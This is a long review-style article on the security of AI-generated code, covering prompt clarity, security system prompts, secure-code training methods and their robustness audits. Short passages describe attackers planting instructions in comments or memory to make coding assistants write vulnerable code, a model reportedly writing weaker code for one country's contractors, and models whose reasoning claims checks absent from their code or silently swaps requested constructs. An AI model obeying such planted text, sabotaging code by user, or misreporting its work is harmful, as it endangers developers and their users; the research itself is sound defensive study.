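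In *gersonkroiz's shortform*, a forum user reports trying to repeat the finding with two of the phrases and a control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4. Using a static analyser as the judge, the user saw no noticeable difference. This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because an increase of 8 points could easily go undetected in a sample of that size and static analysers miss many weaknesses.

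A newer test had a similar result to CrowdStrike's. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable application for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. The gap disappeared after the company Hirundo modified the model to remove its political alignment, which suggests that the model itself was the cause. But the 19% is a relative increase, which could mean, for example, a rise from 20% to about 24%. Hirundo was also promoting its modified version of the model.

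## Do clearer or security-minded requests lead to safer code?

Developers can deliberately change a request by describing the task more fully or by asking for secure code. Both lead to safer code in some experiments, but the gain varies widely across models and types of weakness. Asking for security can also produce more programs that don't work.

### Four levels of clarity

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, tested whether vague requests lead to less secure code. (This is a different team from the one behind ReCode.) Their dataset, CWE-BENCH-PYTHON, contains 165 tasks, five for each of 33 CWE types, and each task asks for one Python function. Experts wrote every task at four levels of clarity while keeping the length similar:

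- **L0**, an expert engineer's request, is precise and complete.
- **L1** is clear about the main steps but only sketches some edge cases.
- **L2** gives the goal and a rough structure, without data types, input checks or error handling.
- **L3**, a novice's request, states only the business need and sometimes contradicts itself.

None of the prompts gives security advice or suggests an unsafe method. Ten models answered them, including CodeQwen1.5-7B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An automated system compared each program with an expert template for the target weakness, and counted the program as vulnerable if the system's confidence that it had a defect was above 90%. The table shows the vulnerability rates for five of the eight groups of weaknesses.

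| Weakness group | L0 (clearest) | L1 | L2 | L3 (vaguest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.59% | 15.00% | 27.81% | 49.84% |
| Error handling | 23.12% | 26.88% | 32.66% | 58.59% |
| Control flow | 14.84% | 18.75% | 22.03% | 36.41% |
| Protection mechanisms | 31.87% | 32.38% | 35.50% | 38.00% |
| Injection | 31.25% | 32.62% | 27.12% | 30.75% |

Vague requests more than tripled the rate for access control but made no real difference to injection. The unweighted average of all eight groups rose from 18.6% to 33.8%, mostly in the last step, from L2 to L3. A novice who starts writing reasonable descriptions therefore gains more than a developer who polishes descriptions that are already reasonable.

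Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by a "path of least resistance", in which the model fills any gaps in a request in the simplest way. A simple access check is usually incomplete. For injection, the simplest program is insecure even if the request is clear, because the obvious way to put a name into an SQL command is to join the two strings. Protection mechanisms such as encryption depend mostly on recalling the right library, and a fuller description does little to help with that.

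They did not test this explanation separately, and part of the effect has a simpler cause. L2 prompts leave out error handling by design, so the resulting programs predictably handle errors badly. A complete description of an access-control task almost has to include who may do what. Much of the experiment therefore removes requirements, as deleting an "only if" condition does. It is good evidence that writing requirements down helps, but weak evidence that models are sensitive to wording alone.

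The security verdicts also need caution because nobody tested the programs by attacking them. As a further check, three language models voted on a subset of the tasks. Their votes showed the same trend, but two of the three, GPT-4o and Grok-3, were also among the models under test. The paper labels its figures for agreement between raters as placeholders, but these cover ratings of the prompts, not the security verdicts.

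It is also unclear which programs the rates include. Wang and colleagues write that they excluded programs that did not work. But the access-control rates at every level match whole numbers of programs out of 640, and the other groups also have constant totals. Fewer programs worked when the prompts were vague, so excluding the failures should have reduced the totals. If broken programs are included and mostly count as secure, the rates understate how much vagueness reduces the security of working code. This might also explain why CodeQwen1.5-7B appears much more secure than Claude Sonnet 4.

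### Making the model think first

Wang and colleagues also tried two techniques that add reasoning. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model works through the task step by step, including how to protect the inputs. In self-correction, the model writes a program, then takes the role of a security expert, looks for flaws and rewrites the code.

| Weakness and clarity | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Self-correction |
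|---|---|---|---|
| Access control, L0 | 13.59% | 13.41% | 14.64% |
| Access control, L3 | 49.84% | 43.41% | 42.41% |
| Error handling, L0 | 23.12% | 27.49% | 28.57% |
| Error handling, L3 | 58.59% | 49.79% | 49.44% |
| Injection, L0 | 31.25% | 18.61% | 14.59% |
| Injection, L3 | 30.75% | 25.57% | 19.79% |

Both techniques worked well on injection, where clarity had made no difference. With the clearest prompts, self-correction cut the injection rate by more than half. For access-control flaws, adding self-correction to the vaguest prompts lowered the rate by only 7 points, while switching to the clearest prompts without self-correction lowered it by 36. Reviewing the code can reveal an SQL command built by joining strings, but it can't reveal who was supposed to have access. Both techniques mention security, so some of the gain may come from the reminder rather than the extra reasoning.

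Models also do not always implement the security measures they describe in their reasoning. *Decalage* (2026) compared the written reasoning of four small code models with the code they produced. A security instruction more than doubled the share of the reasoning that dealt with validation, resource handling and threats, but only partly changed the code. The reasoning often mentioned checks that a text search could not find in the code, and more than a quarter of the functions were stubs, which have a name but little or no content.

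### Stable averages and unstable verdicts

For each of their 660 prompts, Wang and colleagues also made two reworded versions at the same level of clarity. One changed words and sentence structure, and the other changed the order of the information. A language model helped to write them, and experts checked that the meaning and clarity had stayed the same. These are the unweighted averages of the eight weakness groups:

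| Clarity | Original | New words and sentences | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 18.6% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| L1 | 21.3% | 21.4% | 20.6% |
| L2 | 23.0% | 23.6% | 24.9% |
| L3 | 33.8% | 33.2% | 33.5% |

The average rates for the reworded prompts were very close to those for the originals. The largest change in any single group was 5.6 points, far less than the 36-point gap between the clearest and vaguest prompts for access control. The rates for the reworded prompts match smaller totals than the originals (460 programs for access control instead of 640), so the comparison may not cover exactly the same programs.

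This seems to conflict with the single-character changes that made individual programs vulnerable. It doesn't, because an average can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 30 are vulnerable. After rewording, 8 of the secure programs turn vulnerable and 8 of the vulnerable ones turn secure:

| | Secure after rewording | Vulnerable after rewording | Total |
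|---|---|---|---|
| **Secure before** | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| **Vulnerable before** | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The vulnerability rate is still 30%, although 16 verdicts have changed. In general, if b programs turn vulnerable and c turn secure out of N, then

change in vulnerability rate = (b − c) / N,

share of verdicts that flip = (b + c) / N.

The overall vulnerability rate is a poor measure of how many individual verdicts change. If 30 of 100 programs are vulnerable both before and after a prompt change, anywhere from 0 to 60 verdicts could have flipped. In the case of 60, all 30 vulnerable programs become secure and 30 secure ones become vulnerable.

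Cicalese and colleagues found similar average vulnerability rates with and without the removed phrases, and concluded that most removals had no effect on security. But some removals may have made the code safer and others less safe, leaving the average about the same.

In a small experiment reported in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a list of security requirements for each of 28 web applications from BaxBench. The number of applications that worked and withstood every exploit rose only from 17 to 18, but 11 of the 28 verdicts changed, with 6 applications improving and 5 getting worse.

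Some of those verdicts may have changed by chance, since the model wrote each application only once per condition. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*. They ran eight models on requests with and without security guidance, five times per prompt at temperature 1.0, and paired each output written with guidance with one written without it. One set of requests conflicted with good security practice, for example by asking the model to disable certificate checks. Without guidance, 52% of the programs in this set were vulnerable. Guidance lowered that by a net 12 percentage points, to about 40%.

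Ma and colleagues also report that up to 19% of the programs in this set were secure without guidance and vulnerable with it. But random pairing would produce the same figure, because 48% of the programs were secure without guidance and 40% of those would be paired with a vulnerable program (0.48 × 0.40 ≈ 0.19). The figure is therefore no evidence that guidance made the code for any particular task less safe. Testing this would require running each task many times under both prompts.

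For a company that generates thousands of programs, a stable average means that rewording requests will hardly change the total number of flaws. But it may change which programs have them, so a security review of code from one wording doesn't carry over to code from another.

### Telling the model to write secure code

A system prompt can ask for security on every request. Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, compared five system prompts on 424 Python tasks from the CyberNative dataset. GPT-4o and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1-8B wrote one program per task and prompt, and the researchers scanned the results with Bandit and CodeQL. Many answers contained no code, mostly because the model refused:

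| System prompt | GPT-4o answers without valid code | LLaMA answers without valid code |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal: act as a senior engineer and solve the task | 338 | 126 |
| Structured: adds style rules and demands only code | 44 | 51 |
| Guidelines: also asks for secure code and names security standards | 37–52 | 115 |
| Security: asks for secure code without naming standards | 37–52 | 89 |
| Attacker: adds that malicious users may supply the input | 37–52 | 150 |

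Refusals change which programs are being compared. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4o wrote only 86 valid programs, and Bandit flagged 59 of them (69%). With the structured prompt, it wrote 380, and Bandit flagged 289 (76%). The structured prompt led to almost five times as many flagged programs mainly because it led to more than four times as many valid ones. The percentages are not comparable either, because the 69% covers only the tasks that GPT-4o did not refuse. Urmi and colleagues therefore left the minimal prompt out of their security analysis of GPT-4o.

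The same effect may explain the largest apparent improvement in the study. Between the structured and attacker prompts, the share of LLaMA's valid programs with at least one warning fell from 75.0% to 65.0%. But LLaMA also wrote 99 fewer valid programs, and Bandit flagged 103 fewer. The number of programs without a Bandit warning rose only from 94 to 98, so LLaMA may simply have refused the riskiest tasks.

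GPT-4o's refusals were steady across the four longer prompts, so its results are easier to interpret. The share of its programs with a warning fell only from 76.3% with the structured prompt to 72.0% with the attacker prompt, but the warnings became milder. Between those two prompts, the share of findings that Bandit rated as high severity fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, while the low-severity share rose from 32% to 43.5%. Most of the drop in high-severity findings came when the prompt first asked for secure code, and further changes had little effect. LLaMA's warnings showed no similar shift in severity.

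These severity figures are shares of findings, so they don't show whether the number of mild problems grew. If 32 of 100 findings are mild and 26 of the more serious ones disappear, the mild share rises to about 43% without any new problems. The title's claim that prompts redistribute risk rather than reduce it rests mainly on the nearly constant share of flagged programs, in which a program with one trivial warning counts the same as one with five serious ones.

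### When the model changes the request

Urmi and colleagues also read the programs for 15 randomly chosen tasks. All of them addressed the task, but some silently replaced a construct that the request required. For example, if a developer asked for a calculator that uses `eval`, the model might parse the expression itself. GPT-4o made such replacements in 3 of the 15 tasks with the structured prompt and in 9 or 10 with the three security prompts. For LLaMA, the count rose from 1 to 3 or 4.

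The sample is small, and many developers would welcome such a substitution, especially since some of the dataset's tasks openly encourage insecure code. The substitution becomes a problem if other parts of the program rely on what the developer specified. Substitutions may also explain some of the milder warnings. GPT-4o sometimes replaced `os.system`, which runs a command through the shell, with the safer `subprocess`. Bandit warns about both, but usually rates `subprocess` calls that don't use a shell as low severity.

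Urmi and colleagues did not run functional tests, but Farinha did. In the BaxBench experiment, the security requirements raised the secure share of working code from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21), but five fewer applications worked, so the share of all applications that were both secure and functional hardly changed. Four of the six newly failing applications were stricter than the task required. One would not start because the benchmark's secret key had only 11 characters, and another required passwords of at least eight characters when the test used `pass1`.

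A real customer might prefer the longer password, so it is debatable whether such a failure counts against the model. Farinha wrote the manual that supplied the requirements and so is not a neutral judge. In the same experiment, a reminder that named the exact weaknesses under test did better, producing 27 working applications, 23 of which were also secure. Few developers could write that reminder, because they would have to know in advance where the model will go wrong.

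Results from other benchmarks are just as mixed. On *RealSec-bench* (2026), which uses tasks from real software projects, security guidelines raised DeepSeek-V3's secure-and-functional rate from 4.76% to 8.57% but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's functional pass rate from 16.19% to 9.52%. *SecPI* (2026) also reports that security prompts can reduce functional correctness, even in frontier reasoning models. In Blain and Noiseux's study, a security instruction lowered the average vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

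Newer agents seem to respond better to security reminders. When Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder to LSCBench, the share of tasks that ended with working, secure code rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models they tried. That is a large gain for one sentence, but most tasks still ended without such code.

### Additions to real requests

Benchmark prompts are tidier than what people type. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, took 1,126 requests from real ChatGPT conversations in which the original answer had contained flagged code. They sent each request to five newer models, either almost unchanged or with one of three additions:

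- an instruction to act as a security researcher;
- a warning that the code has a security issue;
- the warnings that the static analyser OpenGrep had produced for the original answer.

Their risk score gives each finding a weight of 5, 3 or 1 for high, medium or low severity and divides the total by the number of findings. It therefore measures the average severity of the findings, not their number. A program with one high-severity flaw scores 5. Adding five low-severity flaws lowers the score to 10/6, or about 1.7, even though the program is now less secure.

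By this score, the OpenGrep warnings gave the best results for most models, with values as low as 1.57. The highest value, 2.28, came from Qwen3-30B with nothing added to the prompt. Asking the model to act as a security researcher did not help consistently. The prompt also slightly affected which types of weakness appeared, with a Cramér's V of 0.12 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

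The advantage of the OpenGrep warnings is less certain than it appears from the scores. In pairwise tests of severity, the OpenGrep prompt did not differ significantly from the unchanged request, while the security-researcher prompt differed significantly from both. Refusals also varied between models and prompts, so the comparisons again cover somewhat different sets of programs.

The conversations also suggest that few people would add such instructions themselves. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a language model to sort users' first requests by purpose, and it classified 8,017 as code generation and only 21 as secure coding. The model also found only six follow-up messages about security in the English conversations where ChatGPT had produced flagged code.

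## Do methods for making models write secure code survive reworded prompts?

Since few users ask for secure code, researchers have looked for ways to make models write it by default. Three well-known methods, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, did well in their makers' own tests. But an audit from January 2026 found that only a small share of the resulting programs both worked and were secure, and that rewording the prompts reduced this share further.

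### Steering with a learned prefix

As a model reads text, it computes internal numbers for each token, and these influence everything it writes afterwards. SVEN leaves the model itself unchanged but supplies extra numbers of this kind, called a prefix, so the model behaves as if it had read something before the prompt. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) trained one prefix for secure code and one for vulnerable code. A user who wants safer code attaches the secure prefix to every request.

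The training data consisted of 803 pairs of functions, each taken from before and after a security fix on GitHub. They covered nine CWEs. Most of the code in a pair is identical, so the training treats changed and unchanged tokens differently:

1. Where the fix changed the code, the secure prefix learns to make the new tokens more likely, and the vulnerable prefix learns to make the old ones more likely.
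2. At the same places, a contrast term pushes the two prefixes apart.
3. Everywhere else, a penalty keeps the predictions close to those of the original model, so that it can still write working code.

Training minimises the weighted sum of the three parts:

L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL.

For one changed token, the contrast term L_CT is −log[p / (p + q)], where p is the token's probability with the matching prefix and q is its probability with the opposite prefix. Suppose a fix adds the question-mark placeholder to the lookup function. If the question mark has a probability of 0.5 with both prefixes, the term is 0.69. If its probability is 0.8 with the secure prefix and 0.2 with the vulnerable prefix, the term falls to 0.22.

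With the secure prefix, the share of secure programs from the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. After removing duplicates and programs that did not compile, He and Vechev used CodeQL to judge whether the rest were secure. The model's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 14.0% to 11.7%.

He and Vechev also tested changed prompts, reusing the Copilot task about removing an email address, with its misspellings and reworded comments. They found that 100% of the programs were secure under every variant. This result is encouraging but narrow, because it covers a single task and the weakness it targets, SQL injection, had more training examples than any other.

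### Training on pairs of programs

SafeCoder changes the model's weights through extra training. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, built examples that each contain an instruction, a secure program and an insecure one. One instruction asks for a function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure program uses a 2048-bit key, and the insecure one differs only in using a 1024-bit key, which is too short to be safe.

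The training penalizes the model only on tokens that differ between the secure and insecure programs. If the model gives a token probability p, the penalty is −log p for a token in the secure program, which shrinks as the token becomes more likely, and −log(1 − p) for a token in the insecure program, which grows. For the insecure token "1024", the penalty is 2.3 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 at a probability of 0.1. He and colleagues mixed these program pairs with ordinary instructions and answers so that the model would also learn to be generally useful.

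SafeCoder's training pairs come from 145 million GitHub commits, filtered to those where CodeQL reported a weakness before the change and none after it. This left 465 examples, which were combined with SVEN's data. After SafeCoder training, 91.2% of CodeLlama-7B's programs were secure, compared with 66.6% after ordinary instruction training. But CodeQL also judged these programs, so the model may partly have learned what CodeQL accepts. For types of weakness missing from the training data, the share of secure programs rose only from 49.3% to 50.4%.

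### Repairing until the warnings stop

PromSec leaves the model alone and rewrites the prompt. Nazzal and Khreishah (2024), in *PromSec*, describe a loop that works as follows for Python:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a program from the user's prompt.
2. Bandit counts the weaknesses in the program. If it finds none, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, PromSec converts the program into a graph of its possible paths of execution, and a neural network edits the graph to remove weaknesses.
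4. PromSec turns the edited graph back into code, and GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a prompt that could have produced that code.
5. The new prompt goes back to step 1, for up to 20 rounds in the main experiment.

The goal is to minimise αk + βd, where k is the number of weaknesses and d is how far the program has moved from its original function. The weights α and β set the balance between the two. In practice, d comes from comparing graphs, and two programs can have very similar graphs even if one of them crashes. The loop runs no functional tests, but Nazzal and Khreishah separately compared the behaviour of 20 specially written programs before and after repair, using random inputs, and all 20 behaved as before.

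### The audit by each method's own measure

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, had GPT-4o reword the prompts for all three methods. One rewording turned the comments in the code into a student's informal question. Another reversed advice about security, so that a comment might suggest leaving out a check. For SVEN and SafeCoder there was also a version with a single short question and no other comments. The first results use the measures that the methods' makers had chosen, CodeQL for SVEN and SafeCoder and Bandit for PromSec:

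| Prompt | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.7% | 89.0% | 88% |
| Student's question | about 85% | 86.3% | 90% |
| Security advice reversed | about 81% | 80.6% | 95% |
| One short question | about 92% | 86.4% | not tested |

PromSec's rate rose with every change that Tessa and colleagues tried. It reached 98% when they added 200 lines of unused functions.

SVEN's 13-point drop could mean that the model followed the reversed advice, or that the new comments weakened the prefix. A second result favours the latter explanation. When Tessa and colleagues attached the vulnerable prefix instead, the same rewording raised the share of secure programs from 35.2% to 46.3%, whereas following the reversed advice would have lowered it. With either prefix, the rewording moved the share towards the roughly 59% that CodeGen reaches without one. He and Vechev had also found that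 comments simply describing the code as secure or vulnerable gave no control over the security of CodeGen's output, although a comment about one particular check gives the model more to act on.

### Tests that run the code

For the second part of the audit, Tessa and colleagues used 67 Python tasks from CodeSecEval, whose tests check both functionality and security. They expected ten programs per task. The percentages in the next table are shares of the expected programs, so a missing program counts as a failure.

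| Method and prompt | CodeQL: secure | Tests: works and is secure | Tests: doesn't work | No code produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, unchanged | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% | 20.6% |
| SVEN, advice reversed | 61.0% | 1.3% | 38.4% | 37.0% |
| SVEN, student's question | 49.6% | 2.1% | 32.1% | 44.5% |
| SafeCoder, unchanged | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% | 26.6% |
| SafeCoder, advice reversed | 71.8% | 2.8% | 41.2% | 22.2% |
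| SafeCoder, student's question | 37.3% | 1.3% | 18.7% | 54.3% |
| PromSec, unchanged | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% | 0% |
| PromSec, advice reversed | 99.4% | 3.1% | 70.8% | 0% |
| PromSec, student's question | 99.6% | 4.8% | 76.0% | 0% |

The remaining programs ran but failed a test. This group mixes programs that gave wrong results with programs that worked but were insecure, so we can't tell what share of the working programs was secure. Among the programs that ran, the share that passed every test fell from 17% to between 5% and 9% for SVEN, and from 33% to between 11% and 20% for PromSec. Crashes and missing code therefore do not explain the whole loss, but the rest could be a loss of function, security or both.

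The CodeQL column is misleading even for comparing prompts. SafeCoder's rate fell to 37.3% with the student's question mainly because the model produced no code in over half of the cases. For SVEN, CodeQL rated as secure 84% of the programs it produced with unchanged prompts, 97% with reversed advice and 89% with the student's question. By that measure the rewordings made SVEN's code safer, but far fewer programs both worked and were secure in the tests.

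### Why PromSec looked robust

PromSec has the best CodeQL rates in the table, and they improve slightly under rewording, but it also has the most broken programs. One task required reading data from a web request's `form` attribute. PromSec's program instead called `request.get`, which the request object did not have, and crashed. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified the program as secure. In another task, the prompt asked for a function that creates an encryption key, and PromSec produced a script that creates a key without defining the function.

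Such failures occur because the loop stops when Bandit reports no more warnings, which can happen even if the program crashes. Each round also replaces the user's prompt with one the model infers from the repaired code, so details such as function names can get lost. Tessa and colleagues suggest that confusing prompts lead to more rounds of repair and so to fewer warnings. They did not test this, but it would explain why PromSec's score on its own measure rose with every change to the prompt.

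The two analysers showed changes in opposite directions. On the CodeSecEval tasks, Bandit rated 80.7% of PromSec's programs secure with unchanged prompts and 72.1% with the student's question, while CodeQL's figure rose. Bandit also finds little for PromSec to repair on this kind of task. Lunghi and colleagues found that, on the other part of CodeSecEval, Bandit missed nearly all the insecure programs even when combined with Semgrep.

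### An impossible consensus

Tessa and colleagues also report a "consensus" rate, which should count a program only if it passes CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests. This rate therefore can't be higher than the unit-test rate. Yet with unchanged prompts, the consensus rates are 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec, all above the rates in the tests column.

For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus rates are within 0.1 points of the share of programs that GPT-4o alone labeled secure under all three wordings, so the calculation probably left out the unit tests. The unit-test figures are a better guide because they come from running the code and their categories add up to the number of programs each method produced.

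The choice of measure affects the conclusions. When the advice was reversed, SVEN improved from 7.0% to 9.3% by the consensus rates but fell from 5.8% to 1.3% by the unit tests. The paper's headline range for reworded prompts, 3% to 17%, also comes from the consensus rates, while the unit tests give 1.3% to 4.8%.

### Did the rewordings ask for insecure code?

Neither of the two main rewordings clearly preserves the prompt's meaning. If a comment is an instruction to skip a check on incoming data, a model that skips the check is following instructions. The student's question is also less neutral than it sounds, because Tessa and colleagues told GPT-4o to phrase it in a way that could plausibly lead to the weakness. Some of the questions still stayed close to the original request.

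Obeying a bad comment can still be a security failure. Tessa and colleagues consider an attacker who plants text in comments or bug reports that a coding assistant will read. In that case, the developer never asked to remove the check, and a method that promises secure code should arguably resist such text. But this tests whether a model can refuse bad instructions, and a model that fails could still handle honest paraphrases well.

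The version with one short question is closer to an ordinary rewording, though it also removes information. With it, SVEN lost about 2 points and SafeCoder lost 2.6. SafeCoder lost 2.2 points when a single comment was kept in its original form. These losses are small, but they were measured only with CodeQL.

Insecure instructions can also come from outside the prompt. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* that assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini produced more vulnerable code in later sessions when they had stored a user's preference for an insecure practice. The share of vulnerable code rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, and paraphrasing the later requests did not stop the effect.

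### How far the audit can be trusted

The rates for SVEN and SafeCoder are based on few successes. SVEN's 5.8% is about 39 of 670 programs, and with ten programs per task, these could come from as few as four tasks. SafeCoder's drop from 3.0% to 2.8% is about one program. Tessa and colleagues treat the results for both methods as free of random variation because they fixed the seed, the number that determines the random draws. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but at their temperature of 0.4, another seed would have given different programs. He and Vechev used ten seeds for this reason.

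Some of the unit tests are also doubtful. In one task, the description in the code is of a function that decodes a login token and loads it with `pickle`, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data. The test supplies a token in JSON format instead, so a program that follows the description will fail. The test also requires the function to return a sentence about an exception, rather than raise one, when the token is forged. Faulty tests like this lower all the rates, but they don't by themselves explain why the rates fell further after rewording.

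The most serious gap is that Tessa and colleagues did not run the plain models on the same tasks. They conclude that the methods make the generated code less likely to work, but CodeGen solved only 14.0% of HumanEval even without SVEN, so SVEN's low score may be mostly due to CodeGen. Without a baseline, we also can't tell whether SVEN and SafeCoder made the models more sensitive to wording, less sensitive or neither.

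Two other studies have such a baseline for SafeCoder, and they disagree. In the CWEval tests by Peng and colleagues described earlier, SafeCoder roughly halved the share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that worked. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, applied it to the newer Qwen2.5-14B, with one program per task:

| | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
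| CWEval, plain model | 68.9% | 41.2% | 59.8% |
| CWEval, SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | 61.5% |
| BaxBench, plain model | 12.8% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| BaxBench, SafeCoder | 17.1% | 8.4% | 49.3% |

On CWEval, the secure-and-functional rate differs by a single task. On BaxBench, SafeCoder raised the number of secure and functional applications from 15 to about 33 out of 392. The loss of functionality in the older tests may therefore depend on the base model. CodeGen, CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo are far behind current models, so the audit's very low rates are weak evidence of how a method like SafeCoder would affect a strong model.

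### Newer methods

Of the work by the makers of SVEN and SafeCoder, *SecPI*, a 2026 method that several of them helped to develop, comes closest to an answer. A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, first receives programming tasks along with instructions to list possible weaknesses, draft a program and revise it. The target model then trains on the teacher's reasoning and code, paired with only the plain task, so it learns to follow these steps without a security prompt.

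SecPI raised QwQ 32B's secure-and-functional rate on CWEval from 48.2% to 62.2%. It also generalized to new types of weakness better than SafeCoder. After training only on injection weaknesses, QwQ 32B improved by about 9 points on tasks about memory errors. These scores come from tests that run the code, which addresses one of the audit's main criticisms. But like other CWEval scores, they don't measure whether the gain survives rewording.

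*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) introduces SecGent, a repair loop that avoids PromSec's main flaw. SecGent writes and checks its functional and security tests before it generates any code, then keeps them fixed. It accepts a repair only if the functional or security score improves and neither gets worse, so it would reject a repair that removed a warning by breaking a feature its tests cover. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) still depends on analysers, mainly CodeQL, and calls the resulting security rate a proxy.

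*PurpCode* (2025) comes closer to testing hostile wording. Its developers trained a model with reinforcement learning and tested it on red-team prompts, written to make a model fail. They used an analyser, CodeGuru, to judge the security of the code. The test did not pair each prompt with a harmless version, so its results don't isolate the effect of the hostile wording. Patir and colleagues tested a PurpCode version of Qwen2.5-14B on ordinary CWEval prompts and found that 30.3% of its programs worked and were secure, compared with 41.2% for the plain model, mainly because fewer of the PurpCode version's programs worked.

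## Why can code that works reliably still be insecure?

Model B always joins the user's name into an SQL command, so it has perfect functional robustness but writes a vulnerable program every time. Stability means only that different wordings of a prompt lead to the same verdict, whether good or bad.

### What stability guarantees

Although stability is not enough for security, some goals are impossible without it. Code that must be secure under every wording needs security robustness, and if it must also be useful, it needs functional robustness too. The worst-case secure-and-functional rate therefore has two upper limits:

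worst-case secure-and-functional rate ≤ secure-and-functional rate on the original prompt,

worst-case secure-and-functional rate ≤ worst-case functional rate.

The number of tasks that pass both the functional and security checks under every wording cannot exceed the number that pass both under the original prompt, or the number that pass the functional check under every wording. The first limit is guaranteed only if the original prompt is among the wordings tested, because an altered prompt sometimes leads to a secure program where the original did not.

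Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a model's code works and is secure for 40 with the original prompts, and works under every wording for 70. The worst-case joint rate, which is the share of tasks where the code works and is secure under every wording, is then at most 40%. That limit would still be 40% if the code worked under every wording for all 100 tasks. The rate could even be 0%, if at least one wording led to insecure code for each of the 40 tasks. High functional robustness is therefore necessary for a high worst-case joint rate, but not sufficient.

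### Ordinary inputs and hostile ones

A functional test tries a small number of inputs that the developer had in mind, while an attacker searches for the one input that does damage. Take log injection (CWE-117), in which a visitor forges entries in a program's log. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found the same construction in Python programs from several model families:

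```python
f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

If a program logs each message it receives, the message "hello" adds one correct line to the log. An attacker can send "hello", a line break and the text `[09:15] Received: payment approved`. The log then contains two entries, and the forged one looks genuine. Removing line breaks from the message would prevent this, but a test that uses only one-line messages passes with or without this fix.

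Running more tests of the same kind helps very little. If one input in a million triggers a flaw, a thousand random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, while an attacker who understands the flaw needs only one attempt.

Sometimes a program becomes less secure because it can do more. One CWEval task is to write a function that searches a text for a pattern supplied by the caller. Earlier models wrote a plain text search. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek more often treat the pattern as a regular expression, a small language for describing text. That makes the function more flexible, but the caller now controls both the pattern and the text. With the pattern `(a+)+$` and a text of thirty a's followed by a b, many regular-expression engines try hundreds of millions of ways to group the letters before reporting that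 there is no match. A few such requests can fully occupy a server.

### What the request leaves open

The ChatGPT conversations described earlier suggest that developers seldom mention security. A request to look up a user by name can be met with either the joined or the parameterised version, so which one the model writes depends on other factors, partly its training data. Siddiq and colleagues point out that models learn from large collections of open-source code, which contain both secure and insecure habits.

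The security of working code also depends on the libraries the model uses. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared how often programs in different languages had CWE-347, a weakness involving the signed tokens that a server uses to check that nobody has altered a visitor's login data. In the insecure programs they inspected, the server checked the signature but accepted any algorithm from a certain group instead of requiring a specific one. The weakness appeared in 73% of working Go programs and 71% of working C programs, but only 4% of working Python programs. The Python library won't decode a token unless the program names the permitted algorithm, so nearly every Python program named one.

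Some loaders for YAML, a text format for settings and other data, can run code hidden in a file. Of the working Python programs, 80% had this weakness (CWE-502), and none of the JavaScript ones did. The Python prompt imported an unsafe loader, and most programs used it. About one in five called the safe alternative instead, and those were always secure. The JavaScript loader is safe by default.

Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models follow the shortest path that the language or prompt offers, secure or not. The evidence is good because the same 32 models wrote the code in each language, although the evidence for several of the weaknesses comes from only one or two tasks.

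With the token library, a program that names no algorithm crashes, so a functional test catches the omission. The more often a library makes the insecure choice fail like this, the more often a model that reliably writes working code will also write secure code. Joining a name into an SQL command doesn't cause such a failure, so a functional test can miss the flaw.

### Signs of a flaw before the code exists

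Sternfeld and colleagues looked for signs of insecure code inside the models, before the models had written anything. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged. For two of the three models, the best probe was a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

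p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant. For Qwen3-Coder, a small neural network did better.

The experiment reused the prompts with altered characters and tokens:

1. For each altered prompt, the researchers recorded the hidden state of one layer at the last token.
2. They labelled it according to whether the resulting program was both functional and secure.
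3. They trained a probe on 80% of the examples and tested it on the remaining 20%. Each combination of model, language and weakness had its own probe, provided that at least 10% of the alterations had changed the verdict.

They scored the probes by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen prompt that led to a secure, working program higher than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

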